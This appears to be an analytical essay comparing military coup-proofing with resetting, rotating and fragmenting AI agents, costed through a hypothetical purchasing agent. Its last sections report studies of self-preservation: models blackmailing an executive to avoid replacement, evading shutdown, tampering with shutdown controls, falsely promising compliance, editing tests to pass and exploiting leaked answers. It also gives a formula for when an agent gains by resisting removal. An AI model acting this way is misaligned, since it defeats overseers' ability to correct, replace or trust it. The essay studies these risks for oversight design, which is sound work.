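Talmadge tests her argument by comparing North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were poor, mostly rural dictatorships that had emerged from French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. But only the South's rulers had much to fear from their officers. The South Vietnamese military attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and a coup overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963. North Vietnam had no coup attempts, and many of its leaders held senior posts in both the party and the army.

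Diem gave orders directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and a later president, Nguyen Van Thieu, kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate commands so that they could call on the others if one rebelled. This counterbalancing made it hard for the forces to coordinate in battle. The two presidents also rotated commanders frequently. According to a US Army history, this kept the commanders from gaining their troops' full support.

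Diem's supporters had so many informers on some generals' staffs that the generals hesitated to plan real operations with those staffs. According to Tran Van Don, a former general, Thieu kept able men out of top posts because he feared they would overthrow him.

In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions (those meant for mobile fighting) did no training, and only 4 per cent trained for a month or more. Thieu may not have prevented them from training. When US advisers proposed a six-week refresher course in 1966, unit commanders showed little interest and found excuses to avoid it. Officers who owe their posts to loyalty have little reason to train their units, so promoting officers for loyalty could have reduced training much as a ban would.

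The 1st Division was an exception. It was based near the border with the North, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup, and it faced regular North Vietnamese troops. Thieu put it under Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled tactician with no interest in politics. Truong chose battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge describes the division as nearly indistinguishable from its North Vietnamese counterparts.

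The 1st Division belonged to the same army and state as the poorly trained battalions, so neither national culture nor the country's colonial past can explain the difference. But it also served in the deadliest part of South Vietnam, and its soldiers must have learned a great deal from the fighting. Talmadge's article is mainly about how the two armies worked and does not measure how much better the division fought.

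### Iraq's recovery during its war with Iran

Saddam Hussein changed how he ran much of his army during the war with Iran, which began in 1980. In the war's early years, he promoted officers for loyalty, sometimes punished competent ones, restricted training and kept units from communicating with one another. The army performed poorly, and Iranian troops came within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad.

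Saddam realised that the Iranians or his own officers could remove him if he lost the war. In 1986 he began to reverse almost all of these measures. He promoted officers on merit and encouraged them to train and communicate. He also expanded the Republican Guard, which had protected him from coups, and sent most of it to the front. According to *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (Powell, 2017), the Guard received advanced training and escaped the frequent rotations that had plagued the regular army. A new Special Republican Guard stayed in Baghdad to protect Saddam.

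Iraqi forces fought much better in 1987 and 1988. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) uses declassified documents and new histories of the war to trace this improvement to a change in Saddam's view of the threats he faced.

Since the ruler and the enemy were the same before and after the changes, this is good evidence that coup-proofing had held the army back. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from ending rotation, because Saddam also changed promotion, training and communication, and Iraq used chemical weapons during the war. Iraq's forces improved while they were still divided between a regular army, a Republican Guard and a further guard in the capital, so this counterbalancing was probably not the main cause of the early failures.

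Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* compares Iraq with Iran, whose new rulers inherited the army of the shah they overthrew in 1979 and coup-proofed it only gradually. According to Orbach's summary of the book, Iraqi, Iranian and South Vietnamese units exempt from coup-proofing usually avoided the deficiencies found in the rest of their armies.

### Evidence from many wars

*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) examines whether armies in coup-proofed states perform worse in wars between states. It measures coup-proofing by the effective number of separate ground forces, and performance by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed. The more an attacker had divided its forces compared with the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each one it killed.

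Pilster and Böhmelt argue that coup-proofing harms leadership, initiative and coordination, but their index only counts forces and compares their sizes. It does not cover how officers get their posts or how long they keep them, so the result is evidence about counterbalancing, not rotation. The estimate for counterbalancing may include some of the harm done by rotation, because a ruler who divides his army probably moves its commanders around as well. Sudduth also notes that the troop numbers come from a yearbook, *The Military Balance*, whose experts on different countries seem to have defined forces in different ways.

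Casualty ratios don't show who won. After adjusting for regime type and material strength, Narang and Talmadge's *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* found that states with coup-proofed armies were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, as were states whose armies had a large role at home. Their measures were based on thirteen questions about each country, such as whether it had ever had a coup and whether an intelligence agency watched the army, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*. These questions cover more of coup-proofing than a count of forces does, but they make it even harder to tell how much rotation and counterbalancing each weaken an army.

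These results may understate how much coup-proofing weakens armies, because they come only from wars that took place. Powell (2014), in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force*, studied rulers who start conflicts abroad to distract attention from danger at home. According to Sudduth's summary, coup-proofed rulers have less need for such conflicts and weaker armies to fight them. If the rulers with the weakest armies avoid war, the casualty figures don't include those armies.

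### Civil war

A weak army can also encourage rebels. Powell (2014) found in *Trading coups for civil war* that African states with more counterweights were significantly more likely to experience civil conflict. A ruler with a weak army often has a well-armed guard that ought to be able to defeat a small rebellion. In a later article, Powell argues that the deciding factor is the ruler's fear of a coup, because a frightened ruler will not send the guard away from the capital.

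His main example is Iraq under Nuri al-Maliki, prime minister until 2014. Maliki replaced local commanders and experienced intelligence officers with loyalists, and he took personal control of a special operations force that grew to 10,000. In June 2014 as many as 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 fighters of the Islamic State. In August, as rumours of a coup spread, Maliki stationed elite troops throughout Baghdad.

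Powell tested the argument on 107 countries under authoritarian rule between 1971 and 2011. He counted a civil conflict once fighting had killed at least 25 people in a year, and left out events that were really coups. The table gives his estimates for a country whose forces have an effective number of 3.

| Yearly chance of a coup attempt | Yearly chance that a civil conflict begins |
|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.5 per cent |
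| 10 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 5.8 per cent |

The table compares different levels of coup risk, but not different degrees of counterbalancing. The coefficients that Powell reports make the second comparison possible. If *r* is the yearly chance of a coup attempt in tenths (so 10 per cent is 1), raising the effective number of forces by one changes the logarithm of the odds of civil conflict by:

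−0.298 + 0.775 × *r*

When there is no risk of a coup, the effect of one more force on the odds of civil conflict is slightly negative and not statistically significant. One more force multiplies those odds by about 1.6 when the risk of a coup is 10 per cent, and by about 3.5 when it is 20 per cent.

These estimates fit Powell's explanation but do not test it directly, because he did not measure where rulers kept their guards or how well their armies fought. *Capital gains* (2026) examines the closely related question of how counterbalancing changes the relationship between distance from the capital and the effectiveness of government troops. Counterbalancing could make distant troops either less or more effective. A ruler who keeps his best units at home, as Maliki did, leaves distant troops without their help. But distant troops are also the safest for him to train properly, as Thieu allowed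 at the 1st Division. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much the enemy threatens the government. North Vietnam was trying to conquer the South, whereas the Islamic State seemed unlikely to overrun Baghdad.

Dismissals can strengthen rebels more directly. Sudduth describes research by Philip Roessler on sub-Saharan Africa, where shutting an ethnic group's leaders out of government made the group less able to carry out a successful coup but more likely to rebel. The excluded leaders knew how the government worked and had followers to recruit. This seems to conflict with Braithwaite and Sudduth's finding that civil wars were less likely to resume after purges of top commanders. A possible explanation is that removing one general frightens existing rebels, while excluding a whole ethnic group leads its members to rebel.

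### Making up for a weak army

Sudduth describes research by Brown, Fariss and McMahon, who argue that rulers offset the damage coup-proofing does to their armies by forming alliances and developing weapons of mass destruction. Their global data for 1970 to 2001 support this. If they are right, studies of battles overstate how vulnerable a coup-proofed state is, because an ally or a chemical arsenal may deter an enemy that does not fear the army.

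Alliances could also cause coup-proofing. Talmadge argues that American protection shielded South Vietnam from the threat that might have pushed its rulers to build a better army. When South Vietnamese troops fought badly, the United States tended to send more of its own. South Vietnam's presidents could therefore tolerate a weak army as long as the Americans stayed.

### Whether rulers can avoid the loss

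Some measures seem to weaken armies much less than others. Orbach notes that the political scientists Jasen Castillo and Dan Reiter both think Hitler controlled the German army without badly weakening it. For most of his rule, he relied on bribing generals, spreading Nazi ideology and building up parallel forces such as the SS. German soldiers trained thoroughly, and officers below the very top rose mainly on merit. In 1939 and 1940, many commanders criticised the plan to attack France, and none came to harm.

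The German case suggests that a ruler can keep a counterweight to the army without giving up training or promotion on merit. It is weaker evidence that mild measures keep a ruler safe. Officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, and a senior Gestapo official complained that fellow officers had sheltered the plotters. The regime then purged hundreds of officers. Orbach thinks the purge might have done serious damage if the army had not collapsed within months for other reasons.

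Talmadge doubts that a ruler who fears a coup would rely on a parallel force alone. Even a good parallel force might not defeat an effective professional army, so the ruler has a reason to weaken the army as well. The Soviet Union and Iran both had large parallel forces and still used other measures to prevent coups. On this view, it is mainly rulers with little fear of a coup who can avoid weakening their armies.

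Political officers are another possible way for a regime to keep control with less harm to its army's effectiveness. They are loyalists placed inside military units to watch for disloyalty and report it. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town* (Matthews 2022) studied dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and found that political officers were very effective at preventing coup attempts but did not help to defeat attempts already under way. Because they are scattered across many units, they can hear about a plot but cannot fight together. De Bruin found the reverse for counterweights, which made attempts fail but did not make them rarer.

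Matthews studied coups rather than battles, so his results don't show how much political officers harm an army's ability to fight. North Vietnam's experience suggests that the harm can be small if they cannot overrule commanders. Even its small units had some kind of political officer, and in the early 1960s these officers and the military commanders struggled for power. As the war grew, the commanders came to dominate combat decisions, while the political officers concentrated on indoctrination, morale and soldiers' personal problems. Units openly discussed their failures, and officers were free to report bad news. In South Vietnam, by contrast, surveillance made some generals afraid to plan operations. But North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of a coup, so they could safely let commanders take charge. A regime that feared a coup more might give its political officers greater power over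 commanders.

### Whether weak armies and coup-proofing share causes

Coup-proofed armies might fight badly for reasons other than coup-proofing. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, found that democracies' apparent advantage in war comes largely from traits that tend to accompany democracy, including a skilled population and good relations between soldiers and civilians. Similarly, a country with poor schools and weak institutions might have both unskilled soldiers and frequent coups. Its ruler would then have good reason to coup-proof an army that was already weak.

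Defeat can also lead to coups. In early 2012, Malian soldiers complained that their government was not giving them enough to fight Islamist rebels, who were gaining ground. In March a mutiny at an army base turned into a coup that removed President Amadou Toumani Touré. Rulers who learn from such cases may coup-proof an army because it is losing, and its poor record would then be a cause of the coup-proofing rather than an effect.

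Comparisons within one army avoid much of this problem, because the exempt units and the rest share schools, institutions and a ruler. But rulers choose which units to exempt and whom to put in them. Thieu gave the 1st Division a general with a proven record, and Saddam moved skilled soldiers from the regular army into the Republican Guard. Such choices improve the exempt units and weaken the others, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the rules.

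## What these measures cost AI agents

A company can test how resetting affects an AI agent by giving identical copies the same tasks and resetting only some of them. Nobody can run this comparison on an army, because it can't fight the same battle twice, once with coup-proofing and once without. Rotating, resetting and fragmenting agents has five main drawbacks.

| Cost | What causes it | At the pump company |
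|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Resets, and rotation without notes | A new instance relies on the foundry that runs late every August |
| Handover time | Rotation and resets | The new instance reads a file and works out which orders are open |
| Coordination | Fragmentation | The approving instance has to ask why the other chose this supplier |
| Extra computing | All three measures, fragmentation most | Three instances read the same contract |
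| Human effort | Short-lived permissions, split permissions and checked handovers | The finance director approves orders and reads notes |

### What an agent loses with its memory

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks with and without resets. With resets, every task began in a fresh session. Without them, one agent worked through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks in a single session, keeping its conversation and files. On average, Opus 4.6's success rate without resets was within 1.7 percentage points of its rate with them and GPT-5.4's was within 0.3, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's was 5.9 points lower without resets. Resetting after every task therefore reduced these models' success rates little or not at all.

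The models had to do more work when their sessions were broken up. In unbroken sessions they wrote 20 to 60 per cent fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). On the programming tasks they also opened 24 to 32 per cent fewer files, because they already knew the code. On the assistant tasks, the saving began with the second task. The total computing bill fell by less than this, if at all, because the models had a longer history to read each time.

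Resets do more harm when the work depends on facts that an agent can only discover on the job. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, designed tasks of this kind in six fields. One consists of 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. The agent may run 15 trial queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so it pays to remember which column holds the prices. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience, and measured how much of the possible improvement the experience delivered:

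gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 25 per cent, because it has made a quarter of the possible improvement. The best of twelve systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view, gained 25.4 per cent. With the same arrangement, GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2 per cent. These are averages, and gains varied widely between tasks. The coding agent Claude Code gained 65.1 per cent on sales forecasting and 43.6 per cent on the database, but experience hardly helped the best system at poker or at work on an unfamiliar codebase. Purchasing is probably closer to sales forecasting, since foundries have stable habits that an agent can learn from feedback.

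Ordinary programming seems to depend less on experience. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave five models 111 programming tasks, with and without a lesson from earlier work on the same code. With the lesson, success rates rose by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points for four models and did not change for the fifth. None of these gains was statistically significant, even though the researchers had kept only tasks on which the lesson had helped another model. All five models took 4 to 14 per cent fewer steps with the lesson. But two of the three models tested with irrelevant everyday sentences in its place also took noticeably fewer steps, so the lesson's content can't explain the whole reduction. *CoReMem* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. The share of tasks solved rose from 21.0 to 25.7 per cent and the number of steps fell by 17 per cent, but its model had also received extra training in using its memory.

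*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task closer to the pump company's business. The agents bought six related products in separate sessions, and each purchase had to fit the earlier ones, as a stand has to fit a television. The best agents got 79 per cent of the individual purchases right but completed only 12 per cent of the full sets. Every agent had some kind of memory, so the experiment can't show how much a reset would have lowered these scores.

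Agents seem to waste much of what they could remember. In *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant that received exactly the right memories completed 83.9 per cent of its sessions with software tools, compared with 22.4 per cent when it used Claude Code's own memory system. An agent that is reset loses only the knowledge it would otherwise have found and used, which at present is a small part of what it has seen. As memory systems improve, agents will lose more from the same reset.

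### When a long session makes an agent worse

Some of what an agent carries forward is wrong. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.7 per cent for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. DeepSeek v4 Pro was also less careful in long programming sessions than in fresh ones. It made broad changes early and edited existing tests to fit them 542 times, compared with 56 times in fresh sessions.

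The models did worse with room for a million tokens of history than with room for 200,000. With the larger limit, all three scored lower on the programming tasks than in fresh sessions, GPT-5.4 by 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 by 7.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro by 15.1. Agents also often kept relying on outdated information after the database in Asawa and colleagues' test changed halfway through, despite feedback that their answers were now wrong.

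As a history grows, agents also lose track of how its parts are connected. In Qin and colleagues' test, these failures rose from 59.8 per cent of all failures in early sessions to 72.9 per cent in late ones. The purchasing agent might remember the spring shortage and that it was allowed to pay higher deposits, but forget that the permission was only for the shortage.

The Decoder reported that in early 2025, every model tested on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates and rarely recovered. Larger context windows did not prevent this.

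A reset can also remove a discovery that the operator never wanted the agent to make. In a pilot run, Froger and colleagues accidentally left the official solutions to the programming test in a hidden part of the code's history. Agents in unbroken sessions learned where to look and were succeeding every time by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions never used the trick, because each reset erased what they had found.

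Clearing a session can improve an agent's work, as the hourly resets on the simulated island also suggested. But clearing a session is the mildest kind of reset. It leaves the agent's files in place, so the pump company can't count on the same benefit from a full wipe.

Developers may also reduce the weakness through training. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, in long sessions of assistant tasks. Its shortfall in unbroken programming sessions shrank from 20.2 points to 6.0, although the training included no programming.

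### What a handover costs

AI agents can pass on some of their knowledge in minutes, even to a different model, whereas an officer who takes over a division needs months to learn what his predecessor knew. In *Stratum*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) had a Claude Sonnet agent investigate eight real software bugs and leave notes. A smaller model, Claude Haiku, then started afresh on the same bugs. With the notes, Haiku found the faulty file in 21 of 24 trials and read a median of 43,300 tokens, compared with 6 of 24 trials and 196,600 tokens without them.

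This overstates how well handovers work, because both agents worked on the same bugs and the notes could contain the answer, whereas the purchasing agent's successor would face new orders. Froger and colleagues give a more modest estimate. Their software summarised the history whenever a programming session grew too long, so the agent lost part of its memory. After a summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro's output rose from 29 to 46 per cent of its fresh-session level, and the increase lasted for two tasks.

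A company that shortens the notes to limit an agent's power should expect some loss of skill, as in Liu's games with hidden rules.

### One agent or a team

Fragmentation has drawbacks during every task, not only when an agent is reset. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four team designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All had the same tools and instructions, and each team as a whole was allowed as many steps as a single agent.

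| Kind of work | Single agent's average score | Teams' scores relative to the single agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 per cent | 57 to 81 per cent higher |
| Common business tasks | 62.9 per cent | 11 per cent lower to 6 per cent higher |
| Web research | 31.8 per cent | 35 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 per cent | 19 per cent lower to 2 per cent higher |
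| Repairing software | 52.2 per cent | 2 to 15 per cent lower |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 per cent | 39 to 70 per cent lower |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while others look at the news and the effects on the company's operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. Crafting is harder to divide because its steps have to happen in order. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages. Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well.

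Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. If that holds, teams will help less as models improve. Yang and Shi (2026) tested this in customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, using six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Their team of agents split permissions much as the pump company might. One agent planned and talked to the customer, a second had sole access to the database, and a third advised on policy.

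With a cap on output tokens based on the single agent's use, the team scored 28 points lower on average than the single agent. Without the cap, it matched the single agent at best, and used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, which is the main benefit a company would hope for from the split.

The 28-point loss probably overstates how much splitting permissions hurts performance, because this team's planner never saw the descriptions of the tools it told the database agent to use. The database agent also carried out only about a quarter of the planner's change orders exactly as written. But a company that deliberately keeps information from its instances could create the same handicap.

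There is also a theoretical reason to expect a loss. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) relies on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Write *K* for what one agent knows, *M* for the message it sends to the next, and *A* for the right answer. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then:

*I*(*A*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *K*)

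A message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and it usually contains less. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams with the same reasoning budget. Larger teams also use more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development projects, total token use grew as teams got larger, while use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that.

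Purchasing includes both parallel and sequential work. Five instances can collect quotes from five foundries at once, but someone has to choose the supplier before anyone can approve the order, and approve it before anyone can pay. The company most wants to divide permissions between these sequential steps. It can limit the harm to the work by having one instance do all the research and a second check a short, fixed list of facts before payment, so that little information has to pass between them.

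### People's time

The experiments above count tokens and successes but leave out people's working hours, which can be substantial. As a rough example, if the purchasing agent places 20 orders a day and the finance director spends two minutes approving each, approvals take 40 minutes a day, or 160 hours over 240 working days. If the director approved only the largest tenth of orders, this would fall to 16 hours, but the other orders would be left to automatic limits.

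Resets save some of this effort. As Ding and colleagues point out, an agent that keeps nothing between tasks is easy to vet, because a reviewer has to consider only its current instructions and permissions. If an agent has run for a year, the reviewer must also find out what it learned in that time and whether that still affects what it does.

### How often to reset the purchasing agent

The company has to decide how often to reset the agent. The numbers here are assumptions chosen to show how the drawbacks compare. The agent works eight hours a day, 20 days a month (240 days a year), and gains one unit of independent power each working day.

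If the company wipes the agent and passes on no notes, the new instance loses 4 hours of its first day to rediscovering things. This loss shrinks by 0.2 hours a day and ends after 20 days. A fifth of the agent's power remains after each wipe, mostly in supplier accounts. If the company instead passes on notes that a person has checked, only the first two orders take longer, at 48 minutes each instead of the usual 24, but half of the power remains. The table uses the earlier formula for the ceiling, which divides the gain per interval by one minus the carry-over share.

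| Interval | No notes: hours lost per reset | No notes: hours lost per year | No notes: ceiling | Checked notes: hours lost per reset | Checked notes: hours lost per year | Checked notes: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 4 | 960 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 192 | 2 |
| Weekly | 18 | 864 | 6.25 | 0.8 | 38 | 10 |
| Monthly | 42 | 504 | 25 | 0.8 | 10 | 40 |

An agent that the company never resets would hold 240 units after a year and lose no hours. Without notes, moving from weekly to daily resets wastes only 96 more hours a year, since the agent never becomes good at its job under either schedule. With checked notes, daily resets waste fewer hours than monthly resets without notes, and they limit the agent to 2 units instead of 25.

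Somebody has to check those notes, however. At half an hour each, checking takes 120 hours a year with daily resets, 24 with weekly resets and 6 with monthly ones. If the checker stops paying attention and the carry-over share rises to 0.9, the ceiling under daily resets goes from 2 to 10, the same as under weekly resets with careful checking.

It is generous to assume that notes preserve everything useful and that the carry-over share is the same at every interval. The second assumption is unlikely to hold until the company has found every supplier account. Some knowledge also takes far longer than 20 days to acquire. An agent can learn which foundry runs late in August only by working through an August, and a monthly wipe without notes would erase what it learned.

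### Which of the army's costs carry over

Turkey could not quickly replace the pilots it had purged, but a company can replace an AI instance in minutes because a reset leaves the model's general skill intact. The company can avoid leaving the post empty by starting the successor before stopping the old instance, provided it doesn't let both keep the credentials. It can also make up for lost hours by paying for the computing to run a second copy. Other instances don't need months of working with a new instance before they will follow its instructions, whereas a regiment might need that long with a new colonel.

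Dividing a force still makes it less effective when its members are AI agents. Pilster and Böhmelt found that divided armies suffered worse casualties relative to their enemies, and Kim and colleagues' agent teams did worst on tasks where each step depended on the one before. Someone also still has to acquire local knowledge by dealing with particular foundries. Supervision is still needed too, and it may be a greater burden with AI agents than with commanders. A company that resets an agent every day has to check a handover every day, while an army changes a commander no more than once every few months.

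Local knowledge makes an agent more useful but also gives it independent power. If an agent knows which foundry gives a discount for quick payment, a director may hesitate to replace it because doing so would lose the discount. Passing the knowledge on preserves the agent's value but raises the carry-over share, while wiping it does the opposite.

The company can partly avoid this by moving the knowledge into its own records. If the order book lists every late delivery, the next instance can use that information, and the current one is no harder to remove. This works for facts that can be written down, but less well for a supplier's trust or a sense of which favours are worth asking for. It also doesn't make the company any less dependent on having some AI agent in the post.

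### Why operators choose persistence

Many agents that people use already keep persistent memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, found it in five agents designed for interactive use, including Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Five others, which researchers mostly run on benchmarks, kept none. Customers are unlikely to notice that an old permission still works, though they do notice when an agent asks the same question twice.

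Operators also give such agents more to do. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' experiment with one machine grew into AI-run shops and cafes within about a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that Andon Labs also publicly ranks models on how well they run a simulated vending business for a year, including ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. This ranking rewards developers for building models that can work for long periods without losing track. That ability would remove one of the practical reasons for clearing the models' sessions.

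The commercial pressure may be weaker than this suggests, because memory often helps less than its designers hope. In *VibeMemBench*, four existing memory systems failed to beat an agent with no memory in 11 of 12 pairings with different models. Resets with good notes also take fairly little time. On the assumptions above, a company that resets its agent weekly loses 2 per cent of the agent's hours and uses 24 hours of a person's time. If a competitor cuts its prices, the company is more likely to save the person's time than the agent's, because the agent works just as well, at least for a while, when nobody reads its notes.

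## Two side effects: resistance by agents and power for whoever controls them

The costs counted so far assume that an agent accepts being moved, wiped or replaced. Officers often don't, as Niger's coup of 2023 showed, and coup attempts tend to become more common when rulers dismiss more ministers or create new rival forces. Resets could provoke AI agents in the same way if three things are true:

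- **Foresight:** the agent finds out that its removal is coming.
- **Preference:** it favours staying in place over doing what its principal wants.
- **Opportunity:** it can do something effective before the removal happens.

("Preference" here describes how an agent behaves and implies nothing about feelings.)

An agent can easily learn in advance that it will be rotated or reset. The pump company's purchasing agent reads the office email, so it would probably see the message scheduling its move to travel bookings. An instance that the company wipes every month can't remember the earlier wipes, but it could learn about them from a shared calendar.

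### Why an agent might prefer to stay

The usual argument for expecting agents to resist shutdown is that almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may also have goals that count against resisting, such as respecting what people want. Whether it resists then depends on how it weighs its goals.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can interfere with their own off switch. A simple version shows the idea. Suppose resisting would cut the chance of removal from *g* to *f*. The agent values staying in its post at *u* and whatever follows removal at *v*. Resisting then improves its expected result by:

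(*g* − *f*) × (*u* − *v*)

An agent that cares only about results will resist whenever *u* is greater than *v*. If resisting also carries an expected loss, such as from the risk of getting caught, the gain has to exceed that loss. Take an agent with *u* = 10, *v* = 0 and an expected loss of 1. If it can cut the chance of removal from 90 to 50 per cent, it gains 4 and resists. If it expects another post worth 8, so that *v* = 8, it gains only 0.8 and does not resist. If *v* is still 0 but the company acts so fast that resisting would cut the chance only to 85 per cent, the gain is 0.5 and the agent again does not resist.

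Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on what someone asks. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner tells it to. An AI agent might prefer to keep going until its principal tells it to stop. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models behave this way.

### Models that expected replacement

In June 2025, Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" in which 16 models from several developers handled email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The emails showed each model that an executive was about to have it replaced and had a damaging secret. The model could accept the replacement or blackmail the executive, which nobody had told it to do.

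Anthropic ran each version of the scenario 100 times per model. In one version, the model had instructions to pursue a goal that its replacement would oppose. In another, it had no such goal and the replacement shared its priorities. The table gives the blackmail rates for six of the models.

| Model | Replacement with opposing goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 per cent | 86 per cent |
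| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 per cent | About 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 per cent | 51 per cent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 per cent | 66 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 per cent | 1 per cent |

When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model tried blackmail. So in this setting, the threat of replacement was enough to make many models try it. But models also caused harm without that threat. In another scenario, they were guaranteed that nobody would replace them, but their goals conflicted with the company's, and every model leaked confidential documents in at least 4 per cent of runs.

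The scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its researchers repeatedly revised them to make two of its models misbehave. They made other managers unreachable, implied that persuasion had already failed, and put the secret close to the threat, so the model may have inferred that it should use the secret. Anthropic knew of no case of a model misbehaving this way outside a test.

To check whether the models were just playing along with an obvious fiction, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it called it a test. This is evidence against that explanation, although a model's stated belief may not drive its behaviour.

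Newer models did better when *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of Anthropic's scenarios. They clearly refused to leak documents, and in the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or ran out of space while still deliberating. They may have learned to recognise published scenarios, and the paper calls for harder, less public ones.

Whether a model resists shutdown can depend heavily on how clear its instructions are. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later tested three models with instructions that also explained how to comply,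 and the resistance disappeared. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from models trying to finish their task.

### Resistance in more ordinary work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, such as submitting an analysis before the computer running it goes out of service. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking money from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

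Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 runs in 210 to 37, but telling the agents that their existence was at stake did not raise it. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report the blockage cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. The pump company could similarly give its agent someone to write to if a reset would interrupt an urgent order.

The most recent of these tests, *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found more resistance. It tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person left the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, accept retraining or hand its work to a replacement. The agents resisted in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 runs, and in 70 per cent of those runs the step the person needed never happened. Resistance rates ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1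 Pro.

These figures aren't comparable with the 5.1 per cent in the office tasks, because Zhang and colleagues also counted protests and delays, and most of their scenarios combined several pressures. Some of the behaviour they counted as resistance may even be welcome. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61 per cent of runs, but in 43 per cent of those it handed the decision back to the person.

Several of their results bear directly on rotation and resets:

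- **Giving up access:** agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of runs, when they had to give up access or computing power. A careful rotation takes away an agent's credentials, so it could meet more resistance than a shutdown would.
- **Protecting the work:** an agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 54 per cent when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.
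- **Scheduled steps:** when agents had to carry out the step themselves, 82 per cent of the cases of resistance blocked it. When the step would happen unless they interfered, fewer than half did.
- **Related agents:** some agents had to shut down a subagent or another instance of the same model. When they resisted, they directly intervened to stop the shutdown in 70 per cent of cases.

The clinic's notes are another reason for the pump company to copy its agent's knowledge of foundries into company records before a reset, because the agent would then have less to protect. The company should also cancel credentials with their issuers rather than ask the agent to surrender them, because in 35 per cent of the cases of resistance, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. The company should not put one instance of the agent in charge of resetting the others.

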